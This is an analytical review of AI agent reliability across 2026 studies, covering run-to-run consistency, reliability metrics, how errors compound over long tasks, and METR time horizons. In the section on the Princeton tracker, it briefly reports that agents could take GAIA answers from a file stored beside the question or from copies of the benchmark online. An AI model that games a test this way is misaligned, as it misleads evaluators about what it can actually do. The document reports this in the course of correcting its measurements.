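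GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 differ even more. Their single-run scores are within a point of each other, but GPT-6 Astra passed 231 tasks every time and Kimi-K3 only 68. Kimi-K3 also passed, at least once, 116 or more of the 147 tasks that GPT-6 Astra never passed, so those 147 tasks aren't all broken or impossible.

Most of the variation between runs probably comes from the agents, though the simulated customer might explain some of it, because it sometimes invents facts. Two AI judges flagged such inventions in 10.4% of the customer's follow-up messages to GPT-5.4 and 1.7% of those to Opus 5, but people who reviewed a sample of the flags confirmed only about half. The judges flagged just 1.1% of the follow-up messages to Kimi-K2.6, which still had mixed results on 411 of the 507 tasks.

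The task counts here allow a fairer comparison between models than the published pass^20 scores. For most models, the researchers raised each task's observed success rate to the 20th power, the shortcut that overestimates pass^k. They chose it because the unbiased formula gives zero for any task with even one failure in 20 runs, which makes weak models hard to tell apart. The shortcut gives GPT-5.4 a pass^20 of 30.6% instead of 25.2%. Opus 5's published score of 47.5% equals the share of tasks it passed in all 20 runs, so it isn't comparable with GPT-5.4's 30.6%.

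Most failures were also hard to spot from outside. The researchers examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 models, and 81% had ended normally after the agent changed something in the database.

### Fault diagnosis, data analysis and trading

*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), a smaller study, covers agents that search for the root cause of a fault in a computer system. It compares two OpenAI models, Luna and the stronger Sol, over three runs of each case. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher with Sol than with Luna, depending on the method, but the share solved in some runs and not others fell from 32–36% to 7–8%. Sol's advantage came mostly from reliably solving cases that Luna solved only sometimes.

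Single-run comparisons are also risky with weak models. On Luna, one diagnostic method scored 62%, 69% and 76% in its three runs, while a competing method ranged from 66% to 71%, so either could have scored higher depending on which runs were compared.

In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents used simulated financial data to decide whether one variable predicted investment returns. Each agent analysed every dataset three times. On the 20 datasets with no real relationship, all three conclusions agreed in 80% of cases for Opus, 85% for Sol and 70% for Terra. On datasets with a weak relationship, the figures were 85%, 70% and 70%. For the small open model Qwen3-32B, all three agreed in 45% of cases with no relationship and 15% with a weak one. A researcher who ran such an analysis only once would have seen no sign that a rerun might reverse the conclusion.

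Repeated runs can also differ in how well an agent performs. *Business Arena* (2026) gave agents a business to run in a simulated marketplace and measured their final net worth, with ten runs per model. Differences between models explained 64.8% of the variation in scores, and differences between runs of the same model in the same market explained the other 35.2%. Averaging ten runs gives a dependable ranking for that market, but someone who used an agent once could get a result anywhere in a wide range.

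### The Princeton metrics

All these studies compare final results. Rabanser and colleagues proposed four dimensions of reliability that also cover how an agent reaches its results, how well it handles disturbances, whether it detects its own failures, and how much damage those failures do. They score each dimension from 0 to 1.

**Consistency** has three parts. The first is outcome consistency, the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks. The second covers the agent's path and averages two scores. One compares how often each type of action appears in two runs:

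1 − average Jensen–Shannon divergence.

This divergence is 0 if two runs use each type of action in the same proportions and 1 if they have no type in common. The other score compares the order of the actions:

1 − average of (edit distance / length of the longer run),

where the edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one sequence into the other. Suppose one run searches, reads, edits and tests, while another searches, edits, reads and tests. Both contain the same actions, so the first score is 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two replacements out of four actions, so the second score is 0.5.

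The third part covers resources such as money, time and calls to outside services:

exp(−average of σ/μ),

where μ is the mean use of a resource across runs and σ is its standard deviation. If a task costs $1 on average with a standard deviation of 50 cents, and cost is the only resource considered, the score is 0.61. The consistency score is the plain average of the three parts.

**Robustness** is the success rate under a disturbance divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1. Rabanser and colleagues average it over three disturbances: failing tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions. For **predictability**, the agent finishes the task and then estimates the chance c that it succeeded. The score is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. **Safety** is 1 minus the product of how often the agent breaks a rule and the average severity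 of its violations. The overall reliability score averages the first three dimensions and leaves out safety, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

### The Princeton results

Rabanser and colleagues applied these metrics to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each agent five times on each of 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing and work with files, and on each of 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. Over those 24 months, overall reliability rose more slowly than accuracy. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

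Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* now includes GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but none of the models that lead ShellBench. All four made noticeable gains in accuracy, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced.

The tracker also corrects two problems in the preprint. The old formula for outcome consistency gave zero to any task whose runs didn't all have the same result, so four successes in five runs scored the same as three. The team used that formula when it first reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75%, and the corrected scores run from 0.55 to 0.87. The team also found that agents could get GAIA's answers from a file stored beside the question or from websites that host copies of the benchmark, and blocked access to both.

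Some of the detailed scores are more informative than the total. Agents chose similar types of action from run to run (0.77 to 0.90) but varied more in the order in which they took them (0.58 to 0.78). Most handled failing tools well, but some succeeded almost a quarter less often when instructions were reworded. The most accurate agent, at 80%, gave confidence ratings that barely separated its successes from its failures. When one success was compared with one failure, the success had the higher rating only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

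The least accurate of the 15 agents succeeded on 16.7% of attempts but had the fifth-highest outcome consistency, because it failed consistently.

### What removing the faulty tasks changed

According to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for the cleaned airline set, some of the 24 faulty tasks had answer keys with the wrong passenger details, and others had answer keys that required the agent to cancel flights against the airline's policy. A few tasks called for bookings on dates that had already passed.

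Removing the broken tasks raised accuracy for every agent and safety scores for nearly every agent. Predictability improved most, because agents that correctly reported success were no longer scored as overconfident when their work was marked wrong because of an error in the answer key. Consistency and robustness did not improve reliably. One likely reason is that agents fail broken tasks every time, which counts as consistent.

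The cleaned set is fairer but has only 26 tasks. Each task counts for almost 4 percentage points of accuracy, so modest differences between agents are weak evidence that one is better than another.

### Whether the path matters if the result is the same

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) looked more closely at the paths agents take. Six older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, each attempted 19 short office tasks ten times, for a total of 1,140 recorded runs. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so all the variation came from the models.

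Yagubyan compared the order of tool calls between runs using the same edit-distance formula as the Princeton team, and the average score was 0.87. To compare the inputs given to the tools, such as dates and search terms, Yagubyan divided the number of inputs that two runs shared at each step by the total number of different inputs across both runs. That score averaged 0.69. Agents therefore followed much the same procedure each time but gave the tools different inputs. Their final messages were word-for-word identical less than 5% of the time.

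When an agent used its tools in a highly consistent order across runs, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when the order was less consistent. Consistency in the details had no clear relation to correctness, since many differences were harmless, such as writing "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another.

Yagubyan suggests using the order of tool calls as a warning sign when nobody can check the results. The idea is promising, but the study overstates the link between divergence and error. The grading rules require certain tools, so a run that skips one automatically counts as both different and wrong. The comparison of details also matches calls by position, so one extra call near the start can make every later step look different. Yagubyan found that 60% of divergences began in the first two steps and proposes monitoring only those, but the tasks averaged just two or three calls,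 so those steps made up most of a typical run. Early calls might be much less informative on longer tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that varied paths can be useful, and suggest leaving path consistency out of the score for creative work. They value path consistency where someone must audit what the agent did. For example, a refund process that follows a different sequence of steps for every customer is hard to check, even if every refund is correct.

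For most other work, measuring the harm a bad path might do makes more sense than measuring its similarity to other paths. Banerjee and colleagues describe an agent that charged a customer's order twice. The reply, the required actions and their sequence all passed their checks, and the mistake showed only in the customer's doubled loyalty points. A similarity score would not have caught this if the agent made the same mistake on every run. If two runs reach the same result at a similar cost, with no side effects and no broken rules, the user has little reason to care that they took different paths.

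### Whether reliability follows from accuracy

Developers might not need separate metrics for reliability if they keep raising accuracy, because an agent that never fails is also perfectly consistent. When success rates are high, outcomes rarely vary between runs. If an agent's average success rate is 99.9%, two runs on the same task will have different outcomes at most 0.2% of the time.

Rabanser and colleagues reply that current agents are far below that level, where accuracy can't distinguish between agents like A and B in the earlier example. In *New Paper*, an essay that accompanied the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that agents doing high-stakes work without supervision need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stops being a separate concern. They doubt that agents built on language models are on track to reach that accuracy.

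They also consider the objection that slow progress may still be fast enough. Extending their trend in a straight line would bring agents to 100% reliability in about three years, but they reject that projection because they expect each tenfold cut in failures to be as hard as the one before. Going from 99% to 99.9% would then take as much work as going from 90% to 99%.

Across the tracker's 15 agents, overall reliability and accuracy have a correlation of about 0.92, which gives some support to the view that reliability rises with accuracy. Part of this correlation comes from the predictability score, which rises automatically with accuracy for any agent that is always confident. Reliability rises more slowly than accuracy partly because it had less room to improve, since the least accurate agent already scored 0.69 for reliability. Between that agent and the most reliable one, accuracy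 closes 70% of the gap to a perfect score and reliability closes 58%, so reliability does lag, but by less than the raw increases suggest.

The Thinkingbox results are stronger evidence for the Princeton position, because they show that consistency can rise while accuracy falls. Single-run success fell from 65% for GPT-5.4 to 58% for GPT-6 Astra, while the share of tasks passed in all 20 runs rose from 25% to 46%. But these results also contradict the view that reliability is barely improving, at least if reliability means repeating a success.

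These findings strongly support running each task many times. There is less reason to use a combined score, since the number of successes on each task already shows the difference between GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra. Robustness, confidence and harm need separate tests, and each is easier to interpret alone than as part of an average.

The highest average success rate in any of these studies is 85.5%. Reaching 99.9% would mean cutting the failure rate from 14.5% to 0.1%, a factor of 145. Claude Opus 5 failed about half as often on Thinkingbox as Claude Opus 4.6 did. If every new generation halved the failure rate again, reaching 99.9% would take about seven more generations, and reaching 99.999% would take about seven more after that.

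### How often current models change their results

The studies use different measures, but most can be used to estimate how often two runs on the same task would disagree. With three runs per task, this rate is two thirds of the share of tasks with mixed results. With 20 runs, the published counts give only an upper limit on the rate.

| Model | Work | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
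| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Customer records | 5% |
| Sol | Fault diagnosis | 5% |
| Opus | Data analysis | 12% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Everyday tasks | 18% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Business workflows | at most 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | Business workflows | at most 33% |

For the strongest current models, between 5% and 20% of tasks may come out differently when run again. The kind of work seems to affect consistency about as much as the model does, so a company can't assume that an agent that is consistent on customer records will be consistent on other work.

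None of these studies could have demonstrated 99.9% reliability, even if an agent had passed every run. Thinkingbox has the most runs per model, 10,140, but they cover only 507 different tasks. By the rule of three, a perfect score would still have been consistent with an agent failing on 0.6% of similar tasks.

Most of the tasks are also short. The Thinkingbox workflows need between four and nine actions on average, depending on the type of business. Even among these short tasks, the number of actions is a poor guide to difficulty. Across 14 models, agents succeeded in 40% of runs on travel bookings, which need about nine actions, but in only 33% of runs on insurance claims, which need about five.

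## How errors add up over the steps of a long task

Short tasks like those in Thinkingbox give an agent few chances to go wrong. Moving a company's payment code to a new provider might take hundreds of actions, and an agent that gets 99% of its actions right will probably fail at a task that long. Hardware engineers have a simple formula for this problem, which is a good starting point for agents even though each of its assumptions is partly wrong for them.

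### The series model

Parts are in series when the system works only if every one of them works, like the links of a chain. If a task has n steps in series and each goes wrong with probability ε, the chance of success is

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

An agent with a 1% error rate per step has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, chance of completing 100 steps without an error. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that the chance of success falls below one half at step 69. To have a 50% chance of success over 1,000 steps, an agent needs a success rate of 0.5^(1/1000), or 99.93%, per step, which is about one error in 1,400 steps.

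| Steps | 1% error per step | 0.1% error per step | 0.01% error per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |

Solving for n gives the length at which success falls to a chosen level s:

n = ln(s) / ln(1 − ε).

An agent has even odds of finishing a task of roughly 0.69/ε steps, where ε is the error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles that length. Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk that included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) draw the opposite conclusion from the same curve. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.5% looks trivial on a test of single steps, but it increases the task length at even odds from 69 steps to 138.

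Both readings assume that all steps are equally hard, that errors are independent, and that the agent never repairs a mistake.

### When some steps are harder than others

When steps have different error rates, the chance of success is still the product of the steps' success rates, so an evaluator who knows each error rate can calculate it. But predictions for longer tasks can be wrong if the evaluator uses one average rate. Suppose a task has one hard decision, which the agent gets wrong 40% of the time, and 99 routine steps, each with an error rate of 0.1%. The agent succeeds 54% of the time. If a second task has the same hard decision and 100 more routine steps, the agent will succeed 49% of the time. An evaluator who assumed that every step in the first task had the same error rate would predict 0.54², or about 30%, for the second.

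Agents' steps do seem to be this uneven. *Pushing the Error Frontier* (2026) divides each run into an early part that the agent has mastered and a later part that it hasn't. A shopping agent, for example, may search and open product pages reliably but struggle to choose the right option. In *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), models chose between ways to continue a long piece of work, and their errors were concentrated in choices whose consequences came much later. More reasoning barely helped. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Luna was only 2.2 points more accurate than at the lowest, and GPT-5.6 Sol was 0.2 points less accurate.

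The number of steps in a task is therefore a crude measure of the risk of error. Reading ten files adds much less risk than making one decision about how to store customer data.

### When the agent repairs its mistakes

A broken link stays broken, but an agent that introduces a bug may see a test fail and fix it two steps later. If the agent catches and repairs a share r of its errors, the chance of success becomes

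(1 − ε(1 − r))ⁿ.

If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps and repairs 90% of its errors (r = 90%), only one step in 1,000 leaves a lasting error. The agent then succeeds on 90% of 100-step tasks, compared with 37% if it repaired none of its errors. Reducing the error rate to 0.1% without any repair would have the same effect.

An agent has to find an error before the error does permanent damage. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. In their example, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated at each step, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing for good. Without repairs, about 11% of runs survive 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance of repair at each step, about 60% survive. A contaminated run is then repaired before it fails in 25 cases out of 30, so r is 83%. Raising r to 90%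 would require a 45% chance of repair at each step.

Measured recovery rates on hard cases are far lower than that. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) studied agents in desktop workflows of more than 60 steps that had gone wrong. GPT 5.5 recovered from 21.7% of the faulty states and Claude Opus 4.8 from 23.7%. Most of the original errors were bad decisions that produced no warning on the screen. If r were 24% for every error, the agent in the example would succeed on 47% of 100-step tasks, only 10 percentage points more than with no recovery. This estimate is probably too low, because errors that an agent fixes at once don't spoil a run and so aren't in the sample.

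Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. A typical response changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the agent soon returned to the same loop. Claude, a language model, produced the labels, and no person checked a sample of them. Because every run in the collection failed, these figures can't give a recovery rate, but they suggest that agents often miss evidence they already have.

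### When one error leads to another

If the error rate of each step is held fixed, positive correlation between errors makes a run with no errors more likely, because the errors occur in fewer runs. Suppose two steps each fail 10% of the time. Both succeed 81% of the time if their errors are independent, and 90% of the time if they always fail together.

Dependence between steps is harmful when an error makes later errors more likely and the agent could still recover from the first one. The agent then has to find and repair one mistake while it is more likely to make another. In the pure series model, this dependence makes no difference because the first error has already ruined the task.

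An early error can also make later results wrong without causing any new mistake. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents in long data-analysis sessions, calls this a cascade error, where the current turn is correct in itself but starts from a wrong intermediate result. Cascades were the largest of three kinds of long-session error. Together, the three kinds made up 52% of failures for GPT-5.4 and 69% for Kimi-K2.6. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes the same pattern, with examples such as a missing filter or a wrong ID that every later query reuses. In such a session, counting every wrong output as a separate error would make the agent's error rate per step seem to rise even if it was constant.

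### The injected-error experiment

Sinha and colleagues designed a task to test whether models make more errors after seeing their own earlier ones. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. A step counted as correct if the new total followed from the model's previous one, even when the previous total was wrong.

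All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that result, which doesn't fit a near-perfect start, so the error rate must have risen after the first turn.

A model's error rate may rise during a long task because the conversation is getting longer, or because the model is seeing its own earlier errors. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with made-up ones, controlled what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Smaller models did worse than at the start even with an error-free history, so length alone had some effect. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history grew. Larger models were less affected by length, and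 those with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they too did worse after a history full of errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. A plausible cause is that models learn to continue whatever pattern they see, including a pattern of wrong answers.

The effect disappeared in versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because these models worked out each new answer without referring back to the old ones. Deleting older turns also helped ordinary models, but this works only if the task doesn't need those turns. Telling a model to check its previous total gave mixed results, because the checking used up space and introduced new arithmetic errors.

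Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions reasoning models could do in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. The figure was 2,176 for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those lengths correspond, by the series formula, to about one error in 10,000 steps for GPT-5 and one in 540 for Gemini.

The experiment is strong evidence of cause and effect, since the researchers changed the history themselves. It is less clear how much the effect explains failures in real agents. In published notes on failed runs, Sinha and colleagues found something like self-conditioning in about 20% of failures on GAIA, 48% on the household simulation ALFWorld and 33% on the shopping benchmark WebShop. Those figures are based on judgments about written descriptions, and an agent can also repeat a mistake because the task is too hard for it.

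### Tests from 2026

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) measured different kinds of error separately over 400 steps. The model, Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched off, processed one record at a time and had to keep a count, add two numbers and flag any record it had seen before. It made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Errors in processing the current record stayed near 0.4% per step, but its error rate for spotting duplicates rose from 0.19% before step 200 to 1.1% after it.

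Much of that increase came from harder steps, because duplicates of records from 150 or 300 steps earlier could appear only late in the run. The model missed 7 of 120 duplicates of records from 5 or 40 steps earlier before step 200, and 4 of 100 after it. But false alarms increased from 1 to 39 as the list of past records grew. A rising error rate on a long task may therefore mean that the late steps are harder.

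Serval also changed the model's count by 10 partway through. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. When Serval put a reminder of the true count before each later record, the model corrected itself within two steps in all 20 runs. The model could still count, but it relied on its last answer unless it was given evidence that the answer was wrong.

Real agent logs show dependence too. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, analysed 7,003 runs by 22 models on Toolathlon, a benchmark of everyday software tasks. For each task, Lee listed the tools that more than half of successful runs had used, and treated a call to any other tool as off the path. The overall rate of off-path calls was 18.1%. After one such call, the chance that the next was also off the path rose by 22.7 percentage points. Lee compared calls within the same run, so differences in task difficulty can't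 explain the result.

But using an unusual tool isn't necessarily a mistake. A valid detour may take two calls, and the effect was nearly as large in runs that succeeded (20.7 points) as in runs that failed (24.7 points). Lee's figure is better read as a measure of how long agents stay on a detour than of how much one error raises the chance of another.

Lee found that successful and failed runs used similar tools until about three quarters of the way through, and argues from this that runs drift off course gradually. Wang and colleagues found that the fatal error typically occurred only 18% of the way through a run. Both could be right, because an agent can adopt a false belief early and keep calling the usual tools. Lee's measure would miss such an error because it records only the names of the tools.

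*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) reports the result that departs most from the usual pessimism about long tasks. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had to compute MD5, a standard digital fingerprint, through 196 tool calls. It had to copy four large numbers correctly from call to call, and a single error would make the result wrong. At a 99% success rate per step, the series model predicts success in 14% of runs. With one provider, 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer were correct (62%), which implies a step success rate of about 99.75%.

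Another 71 runs with that provider never produced an answer. If all of them count as failures, the success rate is 20% and the step success rate is 99.2%. Some were development runs that the researchers stopped, so the true rates lie between these and the rates that exclude all 71 runs. The errors also weren't spread evenly. Nearly half of the unfinished runs stopped within the first 24 calls, and seven long runs skipped the same eight rounds of the calculation. Success collapsed when the harness didn't keep the model's earlier reasoning.

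Newer models still do worse as tasks get longer. *ExeWorldBench* (2026), in which models write code for working 3D worlds, groups tasks by number of stages. In the Claude Code harness, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 scored about a fifth as much on 13-stage tasks as on short ones. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less in the Codex CLI harness. These results don't show why scores fall, since a world with more stages may also be harder to design. None of these 2026 tests repeats the injected-error experiment on the strongest current models, so it is still unclear how much self-conditioning affects them.

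*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) offers a formula for error rates that rise during a run. The error rate at step d is

ε(d) = ε₀ + γd/L,

where ε₀ is the rate at the start, γ sets how fast it rises, and L is the number of steps over which the model keeps usable track of its own work. If the rate climbs from 0.5% to 1.5% over 100 steps, the agent succeeds 37% of the time, just as with a constant 1%. Over 200 steps, it succeeds 5% of the time instead of 13%. A success rate at one length can't distinguish the two cases.

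### A study of 23,392 runs

Khanal and colleagues tested ten open models on 396 tasks in coding, web research and document processing. They sorted the tasks by how long a person would need: up to 5 minutes, 5 to 30, 30 to 120, and more than 120 minutes. Each model attempted every task three times in each of two harnesses, which produced 23,392 completed runs. One harness was a plain loop in which the model reasons, acts and reads the result. The other added a notepad, which the model saw again at every step.

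In the plain harness, mean pass@1 was 76.3% on short tasks, 59.8% on medium ones, 50.5% on long ones and 52.1% on very long ones. The best models' scores fell much less. DeepSeek V3 fell from 92.9% on short tasks to 79.8% on very long ones, while Qwen3 30B fell from 75.8% to 34.3%. GLM-4.5 Air had the highest score on short tasks, 94.9%, but came fourth on very long ones with 66.7%. The notepad didn't clearly help any model on the longer tasks, and it lowered Kimi K2.5's partial-credit score by 0.14.

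The type of work mattered more than the averages suggest. The partial-credit score for coding fell from 0.90 on short tasks to 0.44 on very long ones. For web research it fell from 0.80 to 0.63, and for documents only from 0.74 to 0.71. This fits the series model reasonably well, because a document task that takes a person an hour may need only a few tool calls. The slight rise in mean pass@1 from long to very long tasks doesn't fit, because the score would have to fall if the very long tasks were just long tasks with more steps.

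### Whether success fell faster than the series model predicts

Khanal and colleagues claim that success declines faster than (1 − ε)ⁿ and that errors must therefore reinforce one another. In one of their two examples, Qwen3 30B scored 75.8% on short tasks. They assume that long tasks have four times as many steps, so the expected score on those is 0.758⁴, or 33%, but the model scored 22.2%.

This conclusion depends on the assumption that long tasks have four times as many steps as short ones. It reverses if the ratio is above 5.4. At a ratio of six, for example, the prediction is 19% and the model did better than expected. In Khanal and colleagues' examples, a successful run takes 4 to 6 steps on the short coding task and 15 to 25 on a long one, so the ratio could be anywhere from 2.5 to 6.25. For document tasks it is probably much lower.

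The claim also fails for most of the other models. With the same ratio of four, eight of the ten did better on long tasks than the series model predicts. Mistral 24B scored 62.6% against a prediction of 30%, and DeepSeek V3 scored 84.8% against 74%. Only Qwen3 30B and GLM-4.5 Air did worse, and GLM-4.5 Air only narrowly. Several of the gaps are within the margin of error, but together they don't support a general rule that success declines faster than the series model predicts. Limits on steps and tokens could also lower scores on long tasks, even if errors don't build up.

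As further evidence, Khanal and colleagues note that the share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before completing even one subtask rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones. But the first subtask of a very long task could just be harder. They also argue mathematically that correlated errors make it less likely that every step succeeds. When the error rate of each step is fixed, the opposite is true, as the example of two steps shows. Errors may still reinforce one another in these agents, but success rates grouped by task length can't establish that they do.

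### What the variance amplification factor measures

Khanal and colleagues also introduce a variance amplification factor, which is the variance in success rate across long and very long tasks divided by the variance across short and medium ones. The four best models have factors above 2.3 and the other six have factors below 1.3. Khanal and colleagues call a high factor a sign of capability and advise companies to prefer models that have both a high factor and a high success rate on long tasks.

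The factor gives almost no information beyond the mean success rates. If an agent attempts each task once, every result is 0 or 1, and the variance between tasks is p(1 − p), where p is the mean success rate. With three attempts per task, the agent still tends to pass all three or fail all three on most tasks, so the variance stays close to p(1 − p). Dividing p(1 − p) for the longer tasks by p(1 − p) for the shorter ones nearly reproduces the published numbers.

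| Model | Success on shorter tasks | Success on longer tasks | Published factor | Ratio of p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 83.2% | 2.60 | 2.44 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 90.7% | 72.7% | 2.37 | 2.35 |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.7% | 48.8% | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Qwen3 30B | 62.8% | 26.6% | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 4.9% | 0.26 | 0.31 |

A model that stayed at 93.9% on the longer tasks would have a factor of about 1. MiniMax M2.5 has a factor of 2.60 because it did worse on them, so the factor is a poor basis for choosing an agent.

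Their detector for "meltdowns", in which an agent starts to behave incoherently, has a similar weakness. It measures the variety of tools in a window of five calls and raises an alarm above 1.711 bits of entropy, which requires at least four different tools. An agent stuck repeating one call has zero entropy, so it never triggers the alarm. The finding that strong models melt down most often may just mean that they use more tools.

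### Estimating error and recovery from logs

A company can estimate both quantities for its own agent if it keeps full logs of successful and failed runs. Logs of failed runs alone would make recovery look almost impossible, because they leave out most of the errors the agent repaired.

Deciding which steps were wrong takes the most time. Pai and Xian could compare every call with a correct calculation, but most tasks have no such reference, so people have to read the logs. For *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), annotators labelled every step of 2,620 runs and marked the first mistake in each. Six strong models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, could not reliably find that first mistake. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) found that models have particular trouble locating the first error in longer runs. A company that uses a model to label its logs should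 therefore have people check a sample that includes many long runs.

The reviewers should also look for crashes outside the model. Wang and colleagues found that a provider's content filter had ended 26 of 58 runs in one widely used set of failures. In 25 of them, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The orchestrator's call had crashed, but the set's official labels named a different agent as the cause of 21 of those failures.

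Suppose the company labels 100 runs of its bug-fixing agent, each 40 steps long. A step is clean if no unrepaired error comes before it.

| Count | Number | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean steps | 3,300 | |
| Errors on clean steps | 66 | ε = 2.0% |
| Of those, errors the agent repaired | 42 | r = 64% |
| Errors it never repaired | 24 | 0.73% of clean steps |
| Steps taken with an unrepaired error | 700 | |
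| New errors on those steps | 35 | 5.0% |

If each unrepaired error ruined a different run, the agent succeeded in 76 of the 100 runs. With an error rate of 0.73% per step, the series formula gives a success rate of 75% for 40 steps. The close match is only weak evidence for the formula, because both numbers come from the same runs.

Splitting the clean steps by position is a better test of whether the error rate is constant. Suppose the first 20 steps of each run contain 28 errors in 1,800 clean steps (1.6%), and the last 20 contain 38 in 1,500 (2.5%). The difference is 1 percentage point with a standard error of 0.5, so the rate may be rising, but the company needs more runs to be confident. It should also check whether the later steps are harder. A survival curve can't replace this comparison because, as Serval points out, it falls over time even when the error rate is constant.

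The agent errs on 5% of steps after an unrepaired error and on 2% of clean steps. Self-conditioning could explain the difference, but so could hard bugs, since they cause both the first error and the next. Comparing runs on the same bug removes most of the effect of bug difficulty. An experiment is more convincing. The experimenter takes a clean run at step 20, puts a realistic error into the files or the history, and lets the agent continue ten times, then has it continue ten times from the unaltered point. The share of altered runs in which the agent repairs the damage directly measures recovery from that kind of error. The difference in new mistakes between the altered and unaltered runs measures the error's effect on later steps.

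Predictions for longer tasks need wide margins of error. With 24 unrepaired errors, the 95% range for the rate of such errors is about 0.4% to 1.0% per step. For 80-step tasks, the series formula predicts a success rate of 56%, with a range of 44% to 70%. The company should test this prediction by running some 80-step tasks. A result well outside the range would mean that the longer tasks contain different work, or that the agent's error or repair rate changes during a run.

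## How the failure rate changes with the length of the task

Labelling every step of an agent's runs takes a lot of work, so most predictions for long tasks are based on the agent's success rates on tasks of different lengths. An evaluator fits a curve to these rates and estimates the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. METR has published such estimates since March 2025. Other researchers have used its data to study whether an agent's hazard rate, its chance of failing at a given moment if it hasn't already failed, rises, falls or stays level over a long task. The choice of curve has little effect on the estimated length near a 50% success rate, but at 99%, plausible curves can give lengths that differ by a factor of 17.

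### How METR reads off a time horizon

METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results, using the logarithm of skilled-human time because its tasks range from one second to more than 20 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula, which is equivalent to

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(b × log₂(t/h))).

Here p(t) is the predicted chance of success on a task of length t, and h and b are fitted for each agent. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope b sets how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Each time the task length doubles, the odds of success, p/(1 − p), are multiplied by exp(−b).

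Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate q:

T(q) = h × 2^(−ln(q/(1 − q))/b).

tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, lists METR's horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The 80% horizon is 2.45 doublings shorter than the 50% one. Since ln(0.8/0.2) is 1.39, b is 1.39/2.45, or about 0.57. GPT-5's odds of success therefore fall by 43% with each doubling.

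METR groups similar tasks into families and weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family. It computes confidence intervals by bootstrapping over families, tasks and runs.

### Current horizons and their uncertainty

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives a 50% horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The latest figures are in METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's first paper, in March 2025, found a doubling time of seven months.

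A 27-hour horizon means that the agent has even odds on a task that would take a skilled person more than three working days.

Estimates for the longest horizons are imprecise. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Most of that uncertainty came from the choice of tasks, since METR had about 230 of them and none longer than 30 hours. When METR excluded the publicly available tasks, the estimate fell from 12 hours to just over 7, mainly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on a few public research tasks.

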